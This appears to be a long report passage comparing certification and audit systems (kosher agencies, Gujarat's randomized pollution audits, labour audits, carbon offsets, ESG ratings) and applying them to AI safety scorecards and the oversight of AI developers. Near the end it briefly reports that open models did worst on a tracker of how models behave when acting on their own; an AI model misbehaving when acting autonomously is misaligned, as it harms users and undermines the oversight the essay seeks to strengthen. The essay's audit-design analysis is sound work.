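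In Europe, Jewish community councils had held legal power to license the slaughter and sale of kosher meat. American communities had no such power, and anyone who disliked a rabbi's ruling could join another synagogue. In *Kosher* (2013), the legal scholar Timothy Lytton credits private agencies with the eventual reform. His article *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014) describes how the Orthodox Union (OU) became the largest of them. Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg, who took over its certification service in 1950, persuaded food manufacturers that kosher customers in big cities could win them better shelf space. A marketing manager at Duncan Hines recalled that sales of its cake mix to ordinary shoppers rose 40% in two months after certification. The OU certified products for 37 companies in 1945 and 475 in 1970.

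Rosenberg's competitors were mostly congregational rabbis who certified food to supplement small salaries, and the companies paid them directly. Companies paid the OU's head office instead, and its inspectors received a fixed salary whether or not a product passed. Products certified by independent rabbis often carried a generic K, which did not identify the certifier. The OU put its own symbol on packages, so shoppers knew whom to blame for a mistake.

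### How a barbecue sauce gets the symbol

Suppose a company wants to sell a barbecue sauce with the OU symbol and the word "pareve", which tells buyers that it contains no dairy. According to OU Kosher, the company first lists every ingredient and its supplier. A rabbi takes charge of the application, and an inspector visits the factory. OU Kosher's *Steps for Kosher Certification* explains that the company pays for this visit in advance, so the inspector's findings don't affect that fee.

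Staff then check the ingredients against a database of more than a million entries. Most ingredients need their own kosher certificate, and the OU doesn't accept every agency's certificates. A single flavouring can have 30 components, some of them mixtures, so staff may have to research over a hundred ingredients. They also look for omissions, such as a yogurt recipe that doesn't mention gelatin, which is usually not kosher. In the sauce, they might find an artificial sweetener that contains dairy. The company would have to replace it or give up the pareve label.

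A commission of rabbis reviews the application. The company then signs a contract that lists the approved ingredients, the products and the production procedures. An inspector visits again before the Orthodox Union grants the certificate, according to its *Application for Kosher Certification*.

Kosher meat needs a supervisor on site, but for most packaged food the agency relies on visits, which range from weekly to annual. OU Kosher reminds factories in *The OU Visit* (2015) that these visits are unannounced. *Complexities of Kosher Ingredients*, a guide from the ingredient manufacturer Sigma-Aldrich, describes inspectors checking raw materials, batch records and delivery logs. A company that secretly went back to the dairy sweetener would have to hide it from inspectors and falsify its records.

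An agency that finds a serious breach can order a recall, warn the public or withdraw its symbol. In November 2026 a Montreal agency called MK withdrew its certificate from the restaurant Deli Boyz, citing several violations, including meat it had not approved. *MK Withdraws Certification from Deli Boys, Just Steps Away from Aleph Meats* (Marshall, 2026) notes that MK did not say whether this meat was non-kosher or merely certified by another agency. The public learned of the problem quickly but could not tell how serious it was. The owner assured customers that the food was still strictly kosher. Fifteen days after the withdrawal took effect, *MK Reinstates Deli Boyz's Kosher Certification* (Marshall, 2026) reported that the restaurant had resolved the problems and regained its certificate.

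### What keeps the agencies honest

Competition for clients can make a certifier lenient. A private food-safety auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. More than 300 kosher agencies also compete for clients, but Lytton gives several reasons why the leading ones have kept their standards high.

One reason is that agencies depend on each other's approvals. An agency that certifies ice cream has to trust whoever certified the vanilla extract in it, because one non-kosher ingredient can make the whole product non-kosher. So it monitors the extract's certifier closely. If it stops accepting that certifier's certificates, the vanilla maker loses a customer and has a reason to find a better certifier. The OU's symbol is on more than two-thirds of the kosher items in American supermarkets, so a smaller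 agency that the OU rejects has little to offer an ingredient maker.

The same power could be used to exclude honest competitors. In August 2026 the Montreal butcher Aleph Meats sought permission to bring a case against MK before Canada's Competition Tribunal. The law firm MLT Aikins' *Frozen vegetable deal set to be iced by Competition Bureau* reports that Aleph alleges MK uses exclusivity clauses to impede competition. MK says its requirements are religious standards. Outsiders will find it hard to tell who is right, because an agency with high standards and an agency protecting its business would both refuse other agencies' certificates.

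An agency also has reason to be strict because its business depends on its reputation. Food Safety News' *Kosher Certification* (2013) argues that this counteracts the temptation to cut corners. How well it does so depends on the number of clients. An agency that discovers a serious breach can either drop the client, and lose that one client, or keep quiet. Suppose keeping quiet has a 5% chance of being exposed, after which a tenth of all clients leave. An agency with 475 clients would then expect to lose about 2.4 clients by keeping quiet, so it would do better to drop the one. A certifier with five clients would expect to lose only a quarter of a client, even if exposure drove all five away. It would do better by keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure was above 20%.

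Committed buyers make exposure more likely. Of the 12 million Americans who deliberately buy kosher food, 8%, or about a million, are religious Jews. Many of them read ingredient lists, report suspicious labels to the agencies' hotlines and pass on warnings to friends. The agencies publish several warnings a month about their own clients' products. Although these warnings are embarrassing, they give buyers a reason to believe an agency when it reports no problem.

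Finally, the inspectors believe in the rules they enforce. Many religious Jews think that eating non-kosher food damages the soul, even if they do it by mistake, and that causing another Jew to eat it is a serious sin. Many of the rabbis who manage the agencies also lead congregations or teach, so they regularly meet people who rely on their certificates. A rabbi who shares these beliefs would think that no client's fee could justify approving non-kosher food.

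### Error rates and known frauds

The available figures suggest that errors are rare. The OU certifies half a million products each year. Its lawyers investigate about 500 cases of questionable use of the symbol annually and act on about 50, or one per 10,000 products. Between 2005 and 2010, New York State made more than 3,700 inspections at nearly 900 kosher food factories. It found four violations of its kosher fraud law and issued 16 warnings.

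The OU's figure comes from the OU and includes only problems that reached its lawyers. New York's inspectors were independent, but the state dismissed ten of the eleven in 2011. Even so, if the OU's true error rate were a hundred times the rate implied by its figure, 99% of the products with its symbol would still meet its standard.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement since 1925 is due to the agencies, because the old estimates are for meat and New York's later inspections covered factories. Lytton himself points out that a factory saves little by cheating, since it can spread the cost of an inspection over hundreds of thousands of packages. The agencies may have a good record partly because they grew in a business where fraud was less tempting.

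Frauds in the meat trade support this suspicion. JTA's *A history of kosher meat scandals* (2013) reports that in 1986 New York State fined a Brooklyn company just over $1 million for labelling tens of thousands of pounds of non-kosher meat as kosher. Twenty years later, a butcher in Monsey, New York, was found to have been selling repackaged non-kosher chicken for at least ten years. A slaughterhouse exposed the fraud after noticing that he was still selling its brand months after it had stopped supplying him. JTA's *Case of the Non-kosher Chicken Could Spark Changes in Industry* (2006) reports that a private rabbi, not the OU, supervised the business. But an official at OK Kosher, another large agency, admitted that it "could have happened under our watch".

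In Los Angeles, the Rabbinical Council of California withdrew its certification of Doheny Glatt Kosher Meats in March 2013, within hours of receiving surveillance videos. A private investigator had spent about 150 unpaid hours collecting the evidence. But a former competitor told the Jewish Journal (*Doheny Kosher scandal*, 2013) that he had repeatedly reported empty boxes and fraudulent labels to the council since 2010. The Forward's *How Kosher Meat Scandal Exploded in Los Angeles* reports that Doheny's on-site supervisor had also broken the council's rules.

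Both frauds were exposed by people who had followed the boxes or knew who was supplying whom, rather than by shoppers, because repackaged meat looks like any other. After Monsey, one local agency began comparing what its butchers bought with what they sold, which can reveal fraud even when every package looks right. Shared faith did not prevent the Monsey fraud and may have helped hide it, since people there had trusted the butcher as a respectable member of their community.

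### Pressure to certify working conditions

In May 2008 federal agents raided the country's largest kosher slaughterhouse, run by Agriprocessors in Postville, Iowa, and arrested 389 migrant workers. The managers faced charges that included 9,311 alleged labour violations, according to The Immanent Frame, a site about religion. Yated Ne'eman, an Orthodox newspaper hostile to the company's critics, emphasises that a state jury later rejected all the labour charges it heard. But many kosher consumers were shocked that they could not tell from a kosher symbol how workers were treated.

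Morris Allen, a rabbi in Judaism's Conservative movement, which is less traditional than Orthodoxy, was already developing a second seal for kosher food. It covered wages, health insurance and other working conditions, and later animal welfare and the environment. He called it Hekhsher Tzedek. Because *hekhsher* means kosher approval, Orthodox groups accused him of redefining kosher law. Under pressure from the OU, he renamed it Magen Tzedek in 2008 so that it could appear beside the OU's symbol.

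Allen predicted that 15 companies would sign up by the end of 2010. But in May 2013 no product carried the seal, according to The Forward's *Magen Tzedek, Ethical Kosher Seal, Stalled Amid Orthodox Opposition*. Some meat producers feared losing their Orthodox certificates, although the OU said it would not object to the seal. The standards were also demanding. One sympathetic producer had six employees and did not own the slaughterhouses it used, so it couldn't set conditions there.

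The Orthodox response was narrower. In January 2010 the Rabbinical Council of America, which is closely affiliated with the OU, recommended that agencies refuse certificates to companies that broke civil law. Asher Meir, who led the drafting, said in The Forward's *Obey Civil Law, Say New Orthodox Kosher Rules* that the rabbis were offering to supervise only whether food was kosher, and were not setting "a new bar" above the law. Menachem Genack, the head of the OU's kosher division, had earlier said that labour issues were better left to the government, according to a Forward report that Kosher Nexus reposted.

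Genack had a point, although his position could look like an excuse to avoid offending clients, especially as Jewish law forbids the oppression of workers. Rabbis have the moral authority to condemn unpaid overtime, but their training in dietary law does not help them find it in a slaughterhouse's accounts. By relying on civil law, the council could respond to misconduct without pretending its inspectors were experts in employment. A church could similarly make its support for an AI developer depend on what technical auditors find.

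### What carries over to AI developers

Moral authority and expertise coincide unusually well in kosher certification. Whether a disputed ingredient is kosher is a question of Jewish law, and for people who accept a rabbi's authority, his ruling largely settles it. The security of a data centre, by contrast, doesn't depend on what a pope or rabbi rules. Even kosher agencies had to train their staff in food chemistry and factory equipment before they could apply Jewish law to modern food.

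A religious body could hire engineers, but it might be simpler to let engineers run the certifier. Lytton's other example of reliable certification is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which an engineer founded in the 1890s with insurers' money to test electrical products for fire safety. UL charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, and people with no commercial interest in the product reviewed the test results. Its staff called themselves "anti-combustion missionaries", and some accepted lower pay than they could have earned elsewhere. Their commitment to preventing fires seems to have played much the same role as the rabbis' faith, so AI evaluators who fear a catastrophe could perhaps develop a similar norm.

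They would still need a standard to enforce. Rabbis also disagree about the rules, but most American agencies follow common standards, and buyers who want stricter or looser ones can look for a different symbol. Once an agency has chosen its rules, an inspector can usually check on site whether a factory follows them. An AI auditor can check some things this way, such as who has access to a model or whether managers followed their own release policy. But experts still disagree about how much testing is enough, and a test may fail to reveal a model's dangerous ability.

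The small number of leading developers is another obstacle, because a certifier with five clients has little to lose by hiding a breach. One with thousands of clients in other industries, like UL, could afford to drop a developer, but a mistake about AI might do little damage to its reputation in those industries. A church doesn't depend on developers' fees, but few believers would leave it for misjudging an AI company, so protecting its reputation gives it less reason to check carefully than a kosher agency has.

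AI also lacks an equivalent of the million observant kosher buyers. These buyers care about the rules because they believe they themselves will suffer if an agency makes a mistake, and they can punish the agency by buying something else. Most people whom an AI catastrophe would harm do not choose between certificates, and many are not the developer's customers.

Businesses that build on a developer's model might partly fill this gap. A hospital could refuse any model without a certificate it trusts, much as a kosher agency won't certify ice cream made with vanilla of doubtful kosher status. Insurers could also demand a certificate before covering the hospital, as fire insurers did with UL-approved building materials. Hospitals and insurers would have good reason to ask whether the model gives dangerous medical advice or leaks patients' records, but less reason to pay for checks against a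 catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

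## The pollution audit experiment in Gujarat

Kosher agencies pay their inspectors fixed salaries, depend on one another's approval and answer to watchful customers, so we can't tell from their history how much each of these keeps them honest. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gets closer to an answer. Researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors at about half of 473 factories, and false passes fell by about 80%.

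### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

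The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards did little. A factory that disliked a report could hire someone else the next year, so auditors gained business by being known as lenient. Factories said they paid about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly $800. Some auditors and factory managers said a report could cost as little as $200. At such prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the audits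 so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

### What the researchers changed

The four economists worked with the regulator in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose 233 factories at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the old ones. Because the assignment was random, large differences between the groups afterwards were probably due to the new rules.

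Under the new rules, a factory could no longer choose or dismiss its auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of $900, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In these "back-checks", as the researchers called them, the staff measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods.

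In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter earned $800 and the least accurate quarter earned $700. The average fee was still $900.

To find out how truthful auditors were under the old rules, the researchers sent the colleges to some of those factories too, near the end of the second year. They didn't warn the auditors, and the results affected nobody's pay.

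### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At factories under the old rules, auditors reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% above it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. If factories had been keeping their emissions just under the limit, the colleges would have found the same cluster of readings. The auditors were evidently inventing readings low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

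Under the new rules, auditors still placed 39% of particle readings in the band, while the colleges found 14% there. But across all eight pollutants the researchers compared, most of the false passes disappeared.

| Out of 100 readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to the colleges | 56 | 62 |
| Within the limit, according to the auditors | 85 | 67 |
| Excess passes | 29 | 5 |

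Suppose the auditors passed every reading that was within the limit. Under the old rules, 29 of their 85 passes were then false. A regulator who saw a pass could be only 66% confident that the reading was within the limit, compared with 56% without seeing the report. Under the new rules, about 92% of passes were correct.

Some of that improvement occurred because there were fewer illegal readings to hide. The likelihood ratio of a pass, which excludes this effect, rose from 1.5 to about 7, because an illegal reading's chance of passing fell from about two in three under the old rules to about one in seven under the new ones. If the auditors also failed some legal readings, they must have passed more illegal ones than the table implies.

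The new rules worked by changing how audit firms reported, not by attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, its readings were still 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass under the new rules. The same firm was more truthful about some factories than about others, depending on who had hired it and whether anyone might check. Even a careful investigation of a firm's integrity would not have shown how far to trust a particular report, which is a problem for anyone who relies on an endorser's good character.

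### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. The research network J-PAL puts this reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

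The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% when pollution was under one and a half times the limit. A truthful report was therefore much riskier for a very dirty factory than for one slightly over the limit.

The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the improvement in the auditors' reports. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were real, because those factories had long records of violations.

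Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Software now picks each factory's auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice, and factories pay a fixed price for the audit.

### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers made several changes at once, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one. A common pool paid the auditors, who also received a higher fee, couldn't choose their clients and faced a one in five chance that someone would repeat their measurements. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how to audit AI, describes the experiment as showing that audits became more accurate when a common pool paid for them, but the other changes may explain some of the improvement.

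Two findings suggest that checking mattered. When pay began to depend on accuracy, the pollution reported by auditors under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the group under the old rules, even though their factories had been getting cleaner. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old rules after the colleges had recently back-checked one of their clients, apparently because they realised that those factories could be checked too. The researchers did not randomise either of these changes, so both findings are weaker evidence than the main results.

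Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. Without checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee, or take a bribe as well. If factories could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would continue to attract clients. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests will be tempted to skip them, no matter who pays it.

South Korea has tried changing who chooses the auditor without the other reforms tested in Gujarat. Until 1984 the country's institute of accountants assigned auditors to companies, and people thought the audits were poor because auditors had no incentive to improve. Companies then chose their own auditors, and the results were also disappointing. Since 1991 the financial regulator has picked the auditors for certain companies it considers risky.

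*Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013) found no consistent sign that audits improved when the regulator chose the auditor. Auditors picked by the regulator spent fewer hours, and their clients' accounts contained larger unexplained adjustments to earnings. The regulator usually gave up control after a year or two, so an auditor could still hope to stay on by pleasing the client. But the results were similar in cases that lasted more than three years, after which the regulator had to appoint someone else anyway.

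In 2019 Korea introduced a broader scheme, in which companies choose their auditor for six years and the regulator then appoints one for three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, associate these appointments with better reporting. That could be because the regulator chose the auditors, or because a new firm examined the books. Neither Korean study had a direct measure like a back-check, so both inferred audit quality from signs such as suspiciously smooth profits. Together, they suggest that taking the choice of auditor away from the client does not reliably improve audits by itself.

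### Labour audits in 66 countries

Global brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, blocked fire exits, unpaid wages and similar violations. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories, all by one large auditing company. It compared audits of the same factory, so the results can't be explained by, say, larger factories both paying for their own audits and having more violations.

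Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand did (about 5.9 instead of 6.5). They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had inspected the factory before, even after Short and colleagues accounted for factories improving from one audit to the next. Teams with more training reported more violations. Surprise visits made no clear difference.

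The effect of who paid is in the same direction as in Gujarat but much smaller. One likely reason is that the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so suppliers had less chance to shop for a lenient auditor. The evidence is also weaker, because who paid was not random, and without back-checks Short and colleagues could count only the violations that auditors reported. Some factories may really have had fewer violations in the years when they paid.

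### Endorsers who are guests

AI developers don't normally pay a bishop or a philosopher for an opinion, but they do decide whom to invite and invite back. A scholar who writes about AI may value that access more than a fee. A guest who gives a harsh verdict could lose future invitations, much as Gujarat's auditors could lose work under the old rules. The guest can be aware of this without being told.

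India's 2025 national rules assign environmental auditors at random, exclude anyone with personal or professional links to the project, and forbid gifts, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. A scholar who had dined with a company's founders and commented on its plans could not audit that company under such rules. The dinner itself would probably change few opinions, but both sides may want to continue the relationship.

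Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of AI auditors' conflicts of interest, a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and disclosure of financial ties. A register that listed only financial ties would miss most of what could influence a guest, so it would also need to record hospitality, repeated invitations, special access and any confidentiality agreement.

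Someone other than the developer could also choose the visitors. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers having a public body appoint private auditors, and expects fewer conflicts of interest but also delays and perhaps less access to evidence. A church could similarly choose its own delegation and ask every leading developer to host it for the same number of days. Every developer would then have the same opportunity, even if some refused.

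Whether the same inspectors should return to a company is a harder question. The labour audits suggest that familiarity makes inspectors a little more lenient, but *Outsider Oversight* points out that returning inspectors also learn more about the company. An AI developer's systems are complicated enough that an inspector who understands them may be worth having even if they are slightly less strict. Sending one newcomer with each returning team would keep most of that knowledge.

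Gujarat's auditors already had the training to measure pollution, and the new rules gave them a reason to do it and report what they found. Similar rules would not help an endorser who lacks the expertise to judge a developer's safeguards.

The nondisclosure agreements that Anthropic's religious guests signed also make it difficult for outsiders to do a back-check, which requires a second person to examine the same thing and say whether the first was right. A developer could allow back-checks without revealing its research by letting a second group, under the same agreement, re-examine a random fifth of what the first group saw. The second group would publish only how often it reached a different conclusion.

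### When there is no meter

The engineering colleges could measure the same chimney again with the same instrument. Auditors of carbon offsets can't measure a project's savings this way, because they must judge how much carbon it saved compared with what would have happened without it. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) describes a study by Coglianese and Giles of 95 projects that, according to earlier research, had greatly overstated their benefits. Nearly two-thirds of the active auditors approved by Verra, the largest registry of voluntary offsets, had worked on these projects.

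In *Beyond the Headlines*, Verra objects that the researchers selected projects they already knew to be flawed from a pool of 2,485. The study therefore can't be used to estimate an error rate, and a busy auditor might appear on the list after a single mistake. But the study does show that the failures were not confined to a few disreputable firms. As in Gujarat under the old rules, the project developers chose and paid the auditors. Unlike in Gujarat, a suspicious regulator could not have settled the matter by taking another reading.

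Evaluators can check some of an AI developer's safety practices much as auditors check pollution. A second evaluator could rerun a test for dangerous capabilities, count the employees who can copy a model, or read a random sample of incident reports. If the developer didn't know which items the second evaluator would choose, the first evaluator's accuracy would be almost as easy to measure as the auditors' accuracy was in Gujarat.

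For other practices, someone could test inspectors by planting a known problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI developer could similarly let a trusted third party hide a flaw in a copy of a model, or a fictitious incident in the developer's records, before the inspectors arrive. An inspector who missed most of the planted problems would probably miss real ones too, but one who found them all might still overlook a kind of failure that nobody had thought to plant.

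It is hard to imagine a similar test for whether a company's leaders are sincere. A second visitor might agree with the first, but the same people could have charmed both, and no one could tell either visitor whether they were right.

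## Sustainability ratings and AI safety scorecards that disagree

Sustainability ratings, often called ESG ratings, score companies on environmental, social and governance matters such as emissions, working conditions and bribery. A company can do well with one rater and badly with another. In Gujarat, a second reading of a chimney's emissions could show that an auditor's suspiciously low figure was wrong, but investors have no similar way to check which rater is right. Researchers have worked out much of the reason raters disagree. Their work also helps explain why three scorecards of AI developers agree about who comes first but not about everyone else.

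### Three reasons why raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared sustainability ratings from six agencies: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two agencies' scores rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. Moody's and S&P also issue credit ratings, which have a correlation above 0.9. Credit raters all try to predict whether a borrower will repay, and they eventually find out, but no comparable event would prove a company's sustainability rating right or wrong.

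Berg and his co-authors divide the disagreement into three parts, which Berg (2022) presents as questions in *ESG Measurement and Impact*. Scope is which qualities a rater includes, weight is how much each one counts, and measurement is how the rater judges them. Suppose one rater scores two companies out of 10 on emissions and on working conditions, and counts both equally. Company A gets 8 for emissions and 4 for working conditions, while company B gets 4 and 6, so A ranks higher. A second rater could rank B higher by differing in scope, weight or measurement.

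| Rater | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Second rater also counts lobbying, where A gets 2 and B gets 8 (scope) | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Second rater counts working conditions three times as much as emissions (weight) | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Second rater interviews workers instead of reading company policies, and gives A 2 and B 8 for working conditions (measurement) | 5.0 | 6.0 |

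In the real ratings, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. The smallest source is also the easiest for investors to deal with, because anyone who has the category scores can apply their own weights. Differences in scope are manageable too, since an investor who doesn't care about lobbying can choose a rater that leaves it out. Differences in measurement are harder, because when two raters claim to have judged the same working conditions and reach different answers, an investor has to find out how each got its data.

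Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in particular categories. This resembles the halo effect that made fair trade chocolate seem less fattening. Ten good category scores from one rater may therefore contain less information than they seem to.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that the ratings, though noisy, still contain some useful information, especially in how the scores relate to stock returns. But they oppose making all the agencies use one method, because this would lock in an imperfect measure that companies would learn to manipulate.

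### Praise and criticism as evidence

KLD, the oldest of the six ratings, recorded companies' environmental "strengths" and "concerns" separately. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) could therefore test each against companies' actual emissions and rule violations. The concerns summarised past environmental performance fairly well, and companies with more concerns also had slightly more pollution and more violations in later years. The strengths did not accurately predict later pollution or violations.

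One likely explanation is that raters usually record a concern only after an event, such as a fine or a large release of chemicals, whereas a company can earn a strength by starting a recycling programme. A heavy polluter can do that as easily as a clean firm, and may have more reason to.

AI developers earn much of their praise in a similar way, by publishing a policy or signing a commitment. In the 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, some companies with no safety framework of their own got a little credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer called "generic". The scorecard also criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. If AI resembles pollution in this respect, a developer's weakened or dropped pledges are better evidence of how safe it is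 than the commitments it has signed.

But criticism is harder to use in AI, because a rater who only counted published failures would reward companies that kept quiet about theirs. Even with good data, KLD's concerns predicted later pollution only slightly.

### Who judges the AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the widest range of safety practices of the three scorecards. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies and 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Most are academics, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and one runs a youth campaign for AI regulation. Each expert graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades but keeps each expert's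 grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

The evidence came mainly from public documents, outside benchmarks and news reports, plus a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The institute says it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are true. It can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

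Private donors fund the institute. The largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015. Musk's AI company, xAI, has since received an F, so his donation did not get it a good grade. The institute's campaigning is a more plausible source of bias. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These two indicators can't change a company's grade much, but they reward companies for cooperating with the institute.

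For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the French nonprofit SaferAI had its own researchers score only the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The researchers used 65 criteria, borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores, which makes their judgements much easier to challenge than the institute's. A statement that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. The researchers did not check whether companies keep their promises, though they mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, despite having committed to share the results.

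Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, which then came third. The score need not be biased, since a company that follows its assessor's advice should score well. But it shows that a company can climb the ranking by writing a better document, regardless of what it does in its laboratories.

The third scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on how much they disclose. Each company gets a point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses, such as the sources of its training data, the water it used and its measures against theft. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models leads the index, with co-authors at Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized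 the scores.

None of the three charges companies for a score, so they avoid the most obvious problem with TRUSTe. The table gives the results for every developer that at least two of them scored.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (top grade 4.3) | SaferAI, December 2025 | Stanford, December 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
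| Google DeepMind (Google) | 2.01 | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | | 18 |
| Amazon | | 18% | 39 |

SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so some of its scores may have changed since the paper. Stanford's researchers judged models such as Claude 4 and Grok 3, which are now old.

Every company scored low, with none getting better than a C+ from the institute's experts or more than 34% from SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 54%. A company can therefore come first on these scorecards and still be far from safe enough, a problem that Sullivan's grades had too.

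### How closely the scorecards agree

Because the three scales are so different, it is better to compare the order of the companies than their scores. Spearman's rank correlation does this. If *n* companies appear on both lists and *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

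Only five developers appear on all three scorecards: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute ranks them in that order, and SaferAI swaps Google DeepMind and Meta. Those two each have a difference in rank (*d*) of 1, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The same formula gives the correlations for the other pairs of scorecards.

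| Scorecards compared | The five shared by all three | All developers the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute and SaferAI | 0.9 | 0.9 (the same five) |
| Future of Life Institute and Stanford | 0.9 | 0.79 (eight) |
| SaferAI and Stanford | 0.7 | 0.54 (six) |

These correlations look much better than those for ESG ratings, but five companies are far too few for a firm conclusion. Two raters who ranked five companies at random would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Adding a sixth company, Amazon, lowers the correlation between SaferAI and Stanford from 0.7 to 0.54.

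The correlations also depend on which edition is used. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in the same month as the other two scorecards, xAI scored 1.17 and Meta 1.10. With those scores, the institute's correlation with SaferAI falls to 0.7 and its correlation with Stanford to 0.8, although only 0.07 points separated the two companies.

The scorecards agree mostly on the top and bottom of the list. Of the five companies, Anthropic comes first on every scorecard and xAI last. The other three, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, appear in three different orders, and the correlation between SaferAI and Stanford for these three alone is −0.5. A customer would therefore find the scorecards consistent when choosing between Anthropic and xAI, but not between Google DeepMind and Meta.

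### Scope, measurement and weight in AI

The largest differences arise because the ratings measure different things. DeepSeek is ahead of Meta on Stanford's index but close to last on the institute's. Stanford awards points for disclosure, including for publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. The institute's experts wanted to see a safety framework and tests for dangerous capabilities, and DeepSeek had published no framework. Wan and colleagues found that companies with open models tend to be more transparent than others. But *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst on a tracker of how models behave when they act on their own. Both findings can be true, because a company can be open about a model that behaves badly.

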